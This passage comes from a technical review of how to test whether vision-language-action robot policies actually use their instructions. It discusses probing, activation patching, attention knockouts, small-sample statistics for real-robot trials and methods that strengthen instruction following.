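
where the bars denote the square root of the sum of the 40 squared differences. The study used 2,012 images from 78 episodes outside the training data. It compared nine instructions on each image, which took 18,108 predictions and no robot time.

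The policy tracks a visible target in three of its six tasks and searches for one that is out of view in the other three. The table gives each prediction's distance from the one made with the normal instruction, in motor command units.

| Task | Empty | Shuffled words | Unseen sentence | Other tasks' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track the white oval region | 19.2 | 13.2 | 43.0 | 17.9–33.4 |
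| Track the small nodule | 37.9 | 29.3 | 59.2 | 32.9–48.1 |
| Track the orange lesion | 44.4 | 29.4 | 61.2 | 29.8–50.1 |
| Search for the white oval region | 29.7 | 26.1 | 33.1 | 19.7–34.6 |
| Search for the small nodule | 43.4 | 35.9 | 58.1 | 28.8–48.6 |
| Search for the orange lesion | 50.9 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 28.9–54.3 |

The shuffled text always uses the words of the first task's instruction, so only the first row isolates the effect of word order. In the other rows, the text also names a different target or a different kind of task.

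The fifth row shows that a large distance need not mean a correct response. The target in the unseen sentence is "the small bump near the antrum", a rewording of that task's usual target. A policy that understood the sentence would hardly change its movements, but the paraphrase changed them more than deleting the instruction or swapping in any of the other five trained instructions did. The largest distance on that task therefore came from a failure to recognise a paraphrase, so distance alone is not a score for understanding language.

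The distances are still somewhat meaningful. In the same row, the smallest distance (28.8) is for the instruction to track the small nodule, which names the same target.

The study lacks a baseline, the distance between two predictions made with the same instruction but different noise. Without it, we can't tell whether 13.2 is a large change or typical random variation. Adding it would take only one more prediction per image.

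### Information that is present but unused

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the output of one of a network's layers. If the probe can predict a property of the input, such as which object the instruction names, that layer contains information about the property, but the policy may not use it.

Grant and colleagues trained probes on the late layers of their five language-reading policies, and the probes classified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. The prompts included normal instructions, empty ones, negated ones and commands about movement such as "Move slowly". Yet in many scenes the robot behaved much the same whichever prompt it received. When told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 when told to do it.

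The probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the layer represents what a prompt means, because a classifier might separate these types of prompt by their length or by a single word such as "don't".

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues examined the same gap with a more specific question. They asked four policies for a different grocery in the scenes of LIBERO's Object suite and recorded which object the robot clearly went for:

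| Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the training object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

They then trained probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using all 60 combinations of ten scenes and six objects. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

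This rules out one explanation, that fine-tuning had erased the object's identity from the network. But the probes used activity at the instruction's own tokens, where the object's name had entered the network, so finding the name there doesn't show that it reached the part that generates the movements.

A second method, which Jiang, Cao and colleagues call an action lens, examines that part directly and covers all four policies. It converts the activity at an intermediate layer into movements by applying the policy's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. Comparing the results under two instructions shows how much the text has affected the prediction by that layer. Random sentences generally caused the largest changes, followed by requests for another object in the scene and then names of absent objects. Requesting a different grocery therefore influenced the predicted movements,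 but seldom enough to send the robot to that grocery.

Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object produced similar activity in π0.5, but afterwards activity in the middle layers depended mainly on the scene. This fits a vision shortcut, though Jiang, Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change causes the robot's wrong choices.

### Copying activity from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether internal activity affects the output, which a probe can't do. It works as follows:

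1. Run the policy with the normal instruction and save the activity of every layer.
2. Run it on the same image and noise with a corrupted instruction, and measure the error of the predicted movements.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activity at one layer with the saved activity from the normal run.
4. Measure how much the error changes.
5. Do the same for every other layer of interest.

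If $M$ is the error, the effect of layer $k$ is

$$E_k=M(\text{corrupted run with normal activity at layer }k)-M(\text{corrupted run})$$

A large effect means that the difference between the two instructions, as it appears at that layer, matters for the movements.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied the method to the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They used 10,000 time steps from demonstrations of LIBERO's Long suite and corrupted the instructions in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), naming objects absent from LIBERO, reversing directions such as left and right, and deleting the instruction.

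In both models, reversing the directions in an instruction had the strongest effect, and leaving the instruction empty also had a strong one. Rewording it or naming an absent object had comparatively weak effects. The text had the most influence in the early layers of GR00T N1.7, and in the earliest layers and a few later ones of π0.5.

Most of these results come from attribution patching, a shortcut that avoids the separate run full patching needs for every layer. It estimates each layer's effect by multiplying the difference in the layer's activity between the two runs by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the error is to small changes in that activity. Wulff and Cangelosi checked these estimates against full patching on some of the layers. The two agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but were essentially unrelated for π0.5 (correlation 0.089).

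For reversed directions in π0.5, the shortcut estimated effects close to zero at several layers where full patching found large ones. A tester would therefore need to check the shortcut against full patching before relying on it for a new policy.

The size of an internal change can also be a poor guide to its effect on the robot's movements. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction barely changed the overall pattern of internal activity but had some of the largest estimated effects on movement.

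The experiments show that language influences the movements, but not whether the influence is correct, because Wulff and Cangelosi always measured the error against the original demonstration. When "left plate" becomes "right plate", a policy that correctly turns to the right plate and a policy that moves erratically both depart from the demonstration. The strong effect of reversing directions is also hard to compare with the other effects, since only some instructions contain a direction. In the Long suite, the scene nearly always reveals the task, so the weak effect of absent objects may not hold for a suite like Goal.

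Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole episodes and observed the robot's behavior. While π0.5 ran with normal instructions, they saved activity from the part that processes images and text, then copied it into runs with an empty instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% on Goal and from 22% to 70% on Object, with 50 episodes per suite. They also tried editing only the activity at the instruction's positions. Without an instruction, these edits restored the choice of task in four of the five policies (all but OpenVLA-OFT), while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

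They also copied activity from a different task into two late layers of the part of π0.5 that generates movements. The robot then followed the copied task's path instead of its own in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed another scene. A random change of the same size had no such effect. The choice of task thus seems to depend on the part that processes images and text, and that choice seems to have become a movement toward particular positions by the late layers of the movement-generating part.

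### Blocking attention

A transformer's tokens exchange information through attention. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked some of these exchanges and counted how often the robot still succeeded. They either blocked the exchange between images and text while the model processed its inputs, or stopped the movement tokens from using the text or the images later. Each success rate in the table is for 200 episodes.

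| Policy | What was blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| π0.5 | Text to movements | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| π0.5 | Exchange between images and text | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Both of these | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | Images to movements | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Nothing | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
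| OpenVLA | Text to movements | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Exchange between images and text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Images to movements | 44.0% | 32.5% | 16.0% | 1.0% |

The Goal results suggest that π0.5 uses its instruction even when its movement tokens have no access to the text. It scored 96.5% in that condition, while a policy without information from its instruction can't score much above 10%. The instruction must have reached the movement tokens through the image tokens, which had already taken in information from the text. When Shi and colleagues blocked that earlier exchange between text and image tokens, success fell to 11.5%. They nevertheless conclude that π0.5 generates its movements mainly from visual information, which limits the role of language, while OpenVLA depends on both.

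Jiang, Cao and colleagues also estimated how much each type of input contributes to the movements through attention. In π0.5 on LIBERO, they found that instruction tokens accounted for only 25.6% to 27.9%, which they describe as weak. But the estimate counts any information that image tokens picked up from the instruction as part of the image contribution, so it can considerably understate the influence of language.

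In OpenVLA, information seems to flow the other way, from the images to the prompt. The images come first and each token can use only earlier ones, so the prompt tokens can take in visual information but the image tokens never receive the text. That would explain how OpenVLA still succeeded in 44.0% of Spatial episodes when its movement tokens couldn't use the images directly. It also means that blocking the prompt removes visual information along with the instruction, so the zeros in that row aren't evidence that OpenVLA understands language better than π0.5.

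A drop in success after a knockout doesn't prove that the policy needed the blocked information, either. On Long, blocking the exchange between images and text reduced π0.5's success to zero, but also blocking the text's direct route to the movements raised it to 71.5%. Text processed in an unfamiliar way may have disrupted the policy, much as heavily masked instructions hurt π0 more than empty ones did.

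The 39.0% on Long has a similar complication. Blocking only the instruction's own tokens, while leaving in the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, lowered π0.5's score by just 1.3 points on average. Most of the drop on Long must therefore come from blocking these markers.

### Instructions about how to move

The tests described so far concern which task the robot should do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies "how-level" instructions, which say how to carry out a task, such as by grasping a carrot at its green end. The researchers ran five policies in SimplerEnv and collected the failed episodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the video of each failure to write a correction, such as to move the gripper further right before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections and judged that 44 identified the cause of the failure.

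They reran each failed episode from the same start with the correction, with a correction that said the opposite, and with only a new random seed. The policies succeeded in 20.9% of reruns with only a new seed, compared with 10.2% with the original correction and 8.2% with the opposite one. Reversing the correction's meaning therefore made little difference to the success rate.

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, in which one instruction accompanies a whole demonstration while the robot's movements keep changing. They had a language model write a sentence describing the robot's movement in each segment of 43,771 demonstrations, and trained the five kinds of policy on these sentences along with the original instructions. They trained control versions on the original instructions alone.

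They compared the gripper's path under a correction with its path under the inverted correction, and counted the policy as following the correction if the first path went further in the requested direction. Unlike the distance in the endoscopy study, this measure shows whether the actions changed in the right way. The newly trained policies followed the correction in 84.4% of episodes and the controls in 52.7%, where chance is about 50%. The median separation between the two paths in the requested direction was 1.74 cm for the new policies and 0.15 cm for the controls.

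Task success improved much less. The newly trained policies recovered 12.1% of their failures with corrections, 9.6% with inverted corrections and 14.4% with a new seed. Only one of the five, InternVLA-M1, did better with corrections than with a new seed. Moving the gripper further right doesn't guarantee a good grasp, and some failures disappear on a second attempt anyway.

Park and colleagues built three tasks in which success should require the extra instruction. The robot had to avoid an invisible barrier, grasp a named end of a carrot, or put a spoon on a named half of a towel. Among otherwise successful episodes, the newly trained policies followed the extra instruction in none of the barrier episodes, 35.3% of the carrot episodes and 44.4% of the towel episodes. A policy that ignored the instruction would be right about half the time on the carrot and towel tasks.

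The contrast probably arises because the policies learned to respond to the kinds of instruction they were trained on. Most of the training sentences describe a direction of motion, which the path comparison measured, but few mention which side to approach from or which part of an object to use.

### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

Internal and behavioural tests agree best about missing text. When Shi and colleagues blocked both routes from the text to π0.5's movements, its scores on Spatial, Goal and Long were within about three points of those Fang and colleagues measured without an instruction, though its Object score was 11 points lower. The tests also agree about absent objects, whose names have weak effects inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and the robots usually carry on with the original task when given them.

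Probe results and robot behavior conflict most when instructions are swapped on the Object suite. Probes can identify the requested grocery almost perfectly, yet the robot nearly always goes for another one. Both findings can be correct, because the probe tests whether the model contains the information, while the robot's choice shows whether that information determined its movement. Tests of whether a policy follows its instructions should therefore rely on the robot's choice, by swapping the instructions and recording which task it performs.

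The internal tests are more useful for explaining a failure. If probes can decode the requested object from the network's activations but the robot still takes another, the problem is probably in how the policy uses the text, and a better text encoder alone is unlikely to fix it. Patching and knockouts can then help locate where the information stops having an effect.

Measuring action distance before a full test can save time. If a policy predicts identical movements under two instructions on images from throughout the task, it can't be distinguishing between them, and there is little point in running hundreds of episodes. A nonzero distance doesn't establish whether the policy follows its instructions, because a small difference can grow over an episode and send the robot to another object, while a large one may only change its route to the same object.

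## Running the tests on real robots with few trials

A simulator can run 500 episodes unattended. On a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, so many studies run only ten trials per condition. Ten trials can be enough to expose a policy that ignores its instructions, but only if such a policy is unlikely to succeed by luck. Giving the robot more objects to choose from helps, as does running each arrangement with more than one instruction.

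### A protocol for a tabletop test

The following procedure tests whether a robot goes for the object that the tester requested:

1. Put at least two objects within reach, and preferably three or four. Beforehand, place each one alone at every position in the test and request it, to confirm that the robot can grasp it there.
2. Rotate the objects through the positions so that each stands in each place equally often. Otherwise, a habit of reaching to the left can look like a response to the word "milk".
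3. Run every layout once with each object's instruction, in random order, and restore the same starting state each time.
4. Decide in advance how many trials to run, how long each may last and what counts as a choice, such as lifting an object off the table.
5. Have someone who doesn't know the instructions watch silent recordings and write down which object the robot chose and what it did with it. Compare these notes with the list of instructions only afterwards.
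6. Run each layout with an empty instruction as well, to see where the robot goes unprompted.

Three objects can be arranged in three places in six ways. Running each arrangement with three instructions takes 18 trials, and running each with an empty instruction adds six. Blind scoring matters most when the gripper hovers between two objects, because a scorer who knows the instruction may count the trial as a success.

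*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) shows how closely a tester can restore a layout with cheap equipment. The benchmark uses the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and a simulated copy of the arm and its surroundings. To reproduce a simulated layout on the real table, Hickok projected the objects' outlines into the overhead camera's view. Comparisons with a reference image before each of 225 real episodes showed camera shifts of at most 2.6 pixels and brightness changes of at most 7%. Hickok also alternated between the four learned policies in blocks, so that gradual changes in the set-up wouldn't favour one of them. The policies' median attempt times ranged from 38 to 59 seconds, so 18 trials need less than 20 minutes of robot time, not counting resets.

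### What ten trials can show

Suppose the robot chooses the right object in seven of ten trials. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Seven out of ten gives an interval of 39.7% to 89.2%, so the robot might be right nearly nine times in ten or less than half the time. Narrowing the range to about 10 points on either side takes around 80 trials.

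Finding out whether the instruction has any effect can take far fewer. If the tester draws each instruction at random from $K$ objects, a policy that ignores the text and always takes one of them is right with probability $1/K$, whatever its habits. The probability that it gets at least $k$ of $n$ trials right is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^j\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n-j}$$

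The next table applies this formula to two, three and four objects. The last column gives the number of trials needed for a policy that chooses correctly 70% of the time to have at least an 80% chance of passing. The pass mark is a score that random guessing would reach at most 5% of the time.

| Objects | Chance level | Probability of 7 or more out of 10 by luck | Trials needed (pass mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
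| 2 | 50% | 17.2% | 37 (24 correct) |
| 3 | 33.3% | 2.0% | 13 (8 correct) |
| 4 | 25% | 0.4% | 8 (5 correct) |

Adding a third object cuts the number of trials needed by almost two thirds. The saving is smaller if the policy makes more mistakes on a crowded table. An extra object helps only if a policy that ignored the text might pick it up.

Running each layout with every instruction further reduces the influence of luck. Suppose a policy ignores the text and always goes for the same object in a given layout. If each layout has two objects and is run once with each instruction, the policy is right exactly once per layout, so it always scores five out of ten. Real robots are less consistent. A policy that goes for its usual object 90% of the time scores seven or more in about 5% of such tests, compared with 17% when the tester draws every instruction independently. Pairing the instructions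 doesn't help against a policy that chooses between the two objects at random, which still scores seven or more in 17% of tests.

In the 18-trial design with three objects, a policy that ignores its instructions has at most a 4.3% chance of getting ten or more right. One that chooses correctly 70% of the time has a 94% chance. Both figures assume independent trials and apply only to layouts like those tested, so repeating one arrangement eighteen times would provide little evidence about any other.

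### Comparing policies on the same layouts

Pairing also helps when a tester compares two policies, or the same policy with and without some change. McNemar's test sets aside the layouts where both had the same outcome. If $b$ layouts favour one policy and $c$ favour the other, the test asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven:

$$p=2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{j}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\qquad (b\ne c)$$

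Hickok used it to compare a learned policy, Galaxea 0.5, with an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol writes control code and uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping. In simulation, the agent succeeded on 38 of 45 layouts and Galaxea 0.5 on 30. Only the agent succeeded on ten layouts and only Galaxea 0.5 on two, which gives $p=0.04$. Fisher's exact test, which treats the same results as two unrelated samples, gives $p=0.08$. On the real arm, the agent succeeded on 29 of 45 layouts and Galaxea 0.5 on 24. Only the agent succeeded on ten of these and only Galaxea 0.5 on five, which gives $p=0.30$, so 45 real layouts were too few to establish a difference of that size.

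The same reasoning explains why Jiang and colleagues could confirm only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO. Suppose an old policy scores 97.0% on a suite of 500 episodes (15 failures) and a new one scores 98.0% (ten failures). These averages don't show how many failures the two policies share. If the new policy fails only where the old one also failed, their results differ on five episodes, all in the new policy's favour. Five fair coin flips would all favour the new policy 3% of the time. If the two policies never fail on the same episode, their results differ on 25 episodes, split 15 to ten in the new policy's favour. Coin flips would produce a split at least that favourable to the new policy 21% of the time.

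Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated the most and least favourable cases compatible with each pair of averages, using a large-sample version of the paired test that handles each task separately. By their formulas, an improvement on a score of 97.0% can't be significant if it is only one or two episodes in 500, and must be significant if it is eight or more. For three to seven episodes, significance depends on results that most papers don't publish.

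The other 80.2% of claims therefore include real improvements that the averages can't confirm, so 80.2% isn't the share of false records. The confirmed share was 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, partly because those benchmarks have fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between scores. A laboratory with 20 physical trials per policy can avoid this problem by publishing the outcome of every trial.

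### What physical tests have found

Three reports tested robots with competing targets. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (Su, Meo and colleagues, 2025) used a soft arm that bends under contact, *EndoVLA-OOV* used an endoscope in a model stomach, and NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) used a humanoid.

| Robot and policy | What counted | Competing targets | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft arm, OpenVLA-OFT | The requested food ends up on the plate | Orange and milk | 50% | 7 of 10 |
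| Endoscope, adapted π0.5 | The requested target stays in view for five seconds | Two marked regions | 50% if each trial can find only one | 7 of 10 for each target |
| Humanoid, GR00T N1 | The robot takes the requested fruit | Two fruits | 50% | 46.6% |
| Humanoid, GR00T N1.5 | The robot takes the requested fruit | Two fruits | 50% | 93.3% |

A soft-arm policy that ignored the text would most likely pick the orange or the milk, because each went onto the plate in 50 of the 100 demonstrations. The chance level is therefore about 50%, rather than 25%, even though the table also held yogurt and a baguette. With chance at 50%, seven successes in ten are weak evidence that the policy followed its instruction. The robot may have chosen correctly more often than it succeeded, since a dropped orange also counts as a failure.

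OpenVLA-OFT ran this task with FiLM, which feeds the text into the image processing. Kim and colleagues added this component for their two-armed robot. Su and colleagues credit FiLM with directing the policy to the requested food, but they report no run of the task without it, so we can't tell from these trials how much it contributed.

They also taught OpenVLA-OFT and π0 to feed marshmallows to a person, then replaced the marshmallows with an orange. Both policies stopped partway instead of picking up the orange. Su and colleagues say this confirms that the instruction guides the movements, but they don't report the number of trials, and the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The 20 demonstrations of this task all had the same instruction, so the policies had no reason to learn from the text what to pick up. They may have stopped because an orange looks nothing like the marshmallows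 in the demonstrations. Asking for the orange in the same scene would help distinguish the two explanations.

In the endoscopy trials, the policy was told to find one of two targets and ignore the other, and then the reverse. Its 14 successes in 20 trials are slightly stronger evidence than 7 in 10 would be, because a policy that found one target at random each time would do at least as well 5.8% of the time. However, a trial lasts up to 150 seconds, long enough for a wandering camera to pass both targets. Recording which target came into view first would show more clearly which one the policy chose.

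Ten trials per condition can be enough to detect larger effects. On a second endoscope, in animal or human tissue outside the body, the policy found its target in all ten trials with the correct instruction. When the instruction named a different target and region, the policy found the original target in two of ten trials. If the instruction had no effect, the probability of a difference this large would be below 0.1% by Fisher's exact test. The trials show that the instruction changed the search, but they don't show that the robot could have completed the new request, because the newly named region contained no target.

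In other tissue, the success rate was nine in ten with the normal instruction and three in ten with an empty one. A reworded instruction worked in all ten trials. In the comparison on recorded images, unfamiliar wording had changed the predicted movements considerably, but the policy used there was trained on fewer than a third as many demonstrations.

NVIDIA's test comes closest to the protocol above, because the requested fruit was equally likely to be nearer the left or the right hand. The older model, GR00T N1, nearly always put some fruit on the plate but took the requested one in only 46.6% of trials, about the 50% expected from random choice. GR00T N1.5 took the requested fruit in 93.3% of trials. Its overall success rate was 83.0%, so handling errors caused failures in roughly another 10% of trials.

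NVIDIA doesn't state the number of trials, but the published rates roughly fit 30 per model, which would give Wilson intervals of 30% to 64% for GR00T N1 and 79% to 98% for GR00T N1.5. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear because NVIDIA changed the architecture, the training objective and the data together. The company attributes much of the gain in language following to a simpler connection between images and text and to keeping the image-and-text model frozen during training.

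A similar test on another humanoid, the Unitree G1, measured only whether the requested object reached the plate. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, GR00T N1 succeeded in 44.0% of trials and GR00T N1.5 in 98.8%. In trials with five objects absent from those demonstrations, again with two on the table at a time, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 84.2%. Since success requires choosing the right object, the policy must have chosen correctly at least that often.

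*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's newer model follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. This model needs a more careful test because an instruction can affect its movements by several routes. A high-level policy breaks the task into short commands such as "open the fridge door", and an image generator turns each command into pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The robot might therefore fetch the milk because a picture shows the gripper holding it, even if the part that generates movements barely uses the word "milk".

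Someone who wants the milk doesn't care whether the robot gets the request from text or pictures. But a tester who changes only the text and leaves the old pictures in place gives the model two conflicting requests. The tester should instead change the original task and let the system produce new commands and pictures. Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt during training, so the model can also run without the pictures. Comparing runs with and without pictures would show how much the text achieves by itself.

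### How far simulator findings carry over

Hickok ran five systems on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm. None had trained on real data from that set-up, and each used the same weights in both places.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
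| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance once in 120 times, but simulation overstated success by 9 to 31 points. Part of the gap comes from a plastic bin that was much lighter and easier to knock over in reality than in simulation. The agreement in ranking may be specific to this simulator, which Hickok built as a close copy of one table. Hickok cites another study of five policies, with three simulators and 1,115 real trials, in which SimplerEnv's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking on the real robot.

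These are success rates for whole tasks, so they don't show whether wrong choices carry over from simulation to the real robot. A separate experiment gives some evidence. Hickok trained one copy of GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, tested each in its own setting, and labelled the failures by hand. On tasks such as placing one object between two others, the policies picked the wrong object or the wrong reference object in 21% of 256 real failures and 24% of 286 simulated ones. The share was 9% on the real arm and 15% in simulation for familiar objects, rising to 37% and 49% for entirely new kinds of object.

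The simulator was much less reliable for individual episodes. When both copies failed on matching tasks, the type of failure was the same only 47% of the time, little better than chance. The two copies had different training data and the object positions didn't match exactly, so these differences may also have contributed to the mismatch.

Fang and colleagues' trials with three cups on a real arm showed that the vision shortcut also occurs outside simulation. The physical results in this section probably look better than those from the swaps on LIBERO's Object suite because of the training scenes. In the soft arm's demonstrations, for example, the foods were in random positions and the target was either the orange or the milk, so the policy had to use the text to do well, as in LIBERO's Goal suite.

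To try a version of the harder swaps on a real robot, testers could request an object that was on the table during training but was never the target. For the soft arm, that would be the yogurt or the baguette. If the robot delivered the yogurt when asked for it but never when given an empty instruction in the same layouts, the word must have caused the difference.

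## Judging methods meant to make policies follow instructions

Several research groups have proposed ways to make a policy use its instruction even when the scene suggests another task. To judge such a remedy, a tester can run the same swapped instructions with and without it and look for four results:

1. The robot does the instructed task more often.
2. It does the scene's training task less often when asked for something else.
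3. It still does the training task as well as before when asked for it.
4. The gains extend to instructions that nobody used to design, train or tune the remedy.

A fall in the biased rate means little without a rise in the faithful rate, since a robot that does nothing also has a biased rate of zero. If a remedy redirects the robot, the faithful rate should rise by about as much as the biased rate falls. If the biased rate falls much more than the faithful rate rises, the robot has mostly stopped doing the old task without doing the new one. For a fair comparison, the policy without the remedy needs the same demonstrations, because even one or two extra demonstrations per task can raise success.

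### Amplifying the instruction's effect

Counterfactual action guidance, a method by Fang and colleagues, leaves the policy's parameters alone and changes its output. It predicts each movement twice, once with the instruction ($a_{\text{cond}}$) and once without it ($a_{\text{uncond}}$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega=1$, the result is the policy's normal movement. Suppose the soup is to the left of the gripper and the milk is to the right. Without an instruction, the policy would move the gripper 4 cm left (−4). Asked for milk, it moves the gripper 1 cm left (−1). The instruction has shifted the movement 3 cm to the right, but the gripper still moves toward the soup. With $\omega=1.5$, the movement is $-4+1.5\times 3=0.5$, so the gripper moves slightly toward the milk. If the instruction has no effect, the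 predictions with and without it are the same, and changing $\omega$ doesn't change the movement.

The training-free version of the method gets $a_{\text{uncond}}$ by dropping the text from the policy's own input. A stronger version trains a separate vision-only policy to produce it. On the real robot, both versions took about 130 milliseconds per prediction instead of 80, and the separate policy nearly doubled the memory needed.

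The table gives average faithful and biased success rates on LIBERO-CF, in that order.

| Policy | No guidance | Training-free | Separate vision-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 / 78.6% | 0.9 / 76.3% | 2.1 / 41.0% |
| π0 | 9.6 / 45.0% | 9.6 / 27.6% | 10.4 / 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 13.2 / 60.9% | 16.8 / 43.5% | 21.7 / 36.2% |
| X-VLA | 13.8 / 39.3% | 19.5 / 42.6% | 17.1 / 31.1% |

For π0.5, the stronger version raised faithful success by 8.5 points and lowered biased success by 24.7, so the policy often stopped completing the old task without completing the instructed one. For OpenVLA-OFT, biased success fell by 37.6 points and faithful success rose by only 1.7.

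Guidance also appears to disturb the robot's movements. With the training-free version, π0 touched the training object almost as often as before (59.3% of episodes, down from 63.0%) but completed the training task much less often (27.6%, down from 45.0%). X-VLA is an exception to the general pattern. Its biased success rose with the training-free version in Fang and colleagues' results, although they write that it fell.

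With guidance, π0.5 touched the instructed object in 46.3% of episodes, up from 30.8%. On CF-Object, the rate rose from 11.4% to 34.0%, about twice what random picking among six groceries would achieve. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 3.8% on CF-Object. This fits the formula, because guidance amplifies the instruction's effect, which is very small in OpenVLA-OFT.

On a real arm, the stronger version raised π0.5's success by an average of 17.2 points. In the four scenes that tested the choice of object or position, success on the less-practised tasks rose from 31 to 45 of 80 trials. The robot completed the training task instead in 10 of the 80, down from 19. Success on the training tasks went from 34 to 36 of 40 trials. These results meet the first three conditions better than the simulated results do, although Fang and colleagues had given the policy one demonstration of each less-practised task.

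Collecting more demonstrations can work about as well as this method. In the experiment on four such tasks, guidance raised the number of successes in 40 trials from 3 to 8 with no demonstrations of each task, from 8 to 20 with one, and from 22 to 30 with two. For the policy with one demonstration of each task, recording a second raised successes from 8 to 22 without guidance, about the same gain as adding guidance.

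In another group's test, the results depended heavily on the policy and on $\omega$. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang and colleagues applied the stronger version to their cube-and-plate tasks, where the demonstrations cover only same-colour pairs. One version of π0.5 raised its success rate on new combinations from 46.3% to 66.5%, while its success on the trained ones fell from 100% to 96.3%. For a similarly trained π0, raising $\omega$ from 1 to 5 lowered success on the trained combinations from 97.5% to 57%, and success on the new ones never exceeded 5%.

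### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

LangForce changes the training instead. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens to the model's input and pass only their outputs to the part that generates movements. Each token can use only the tokens before it, so the position of the added tokens determines what information they have. Training uses two branches with shared weights. In one, the added tokens come after the image but before the instruction, so the model must predict the movement from the image alone. In the other, they come after both, and only this branch runs on the robot.

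Besides learning the demonstrated movements, the model tries to increase a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\log_2\frac{p(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}=\log_2\frac{p(\ell\mid v,a)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

The left side measures how much more likely the movement $a$ becomes when the model has the instruction $\ell$ as well as the image $v$. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the movement. In LIBERO's Goal suite, a movement that reveals which of ten equally likely tasks is being done gives a value of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. In the soup scene, the image already makes the instruction certain, so $p(\ell\mid v)$ is 1 and the logarithm can't be positive. Even an ideal version of the objective would therefore not reward a policy for using the text in such scenes, where the vision shortcut is strongest.

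In the practical version, Lian and colleagues estimate $p(\ell\mid v,a)$ in the branch where the added tokens precede the instruction. Those tokens contain only information from the image, so the objective trains them to help predict the instruction from the image. It is also unclear why this would teach a policy to rely on the instruction.

On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the tokens alone raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the training method. The gain is weak evidence of better language use, because each of the four tasks has its own scene and the test always gives the official instruction. A policy that became better at grasping an eggplant would gain as much as one that attended more to the word "eggplant". A more informative test would reverse the stacking instruction, as Jiang and colleagues did with other policies, and record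 both possible outcomes.

A real-robot test with vegetables is better suited to the question. Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. A policy with LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, and the same kind of policy without it succeeded in 71. A policy that always fetched the same vegetable could succeed in at most 30 trials, so both must have used the instruction. The difference between them is too large to be due to chance, but the totals don't show how many failures came from choosing the wrong vegetable and how many from dropping one. All four instructions also appeared in training.

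### Supplying the missing instructions

Two other methods change the data directly by pairing recorded images with instructions for tasks the robot didn't do at the time. This is difficult because no recording shows the right movement for the new instruction.

*CAST* generates the missing movements in four steps:

1. Divide each recording into short segments, such as "turn left" or "pick up the corn".
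2. At the start of a segment, show the image and the existing labels to a vision-language model. Ask it for another feasible instruction and the simple command that would begin to carry it out.
3. Have a separate policy, trained to follow only such simple commands, generate a short movement.
4. Add the image, the new instruction and the generated movement to the training data.

Suppose a robot put corn in a pot while a plate was nearby. The new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate", and the simple command "move the corn to the plate". The same image now goes with two instructions that require different movements, so the policy can't predict the movement from the image alone.

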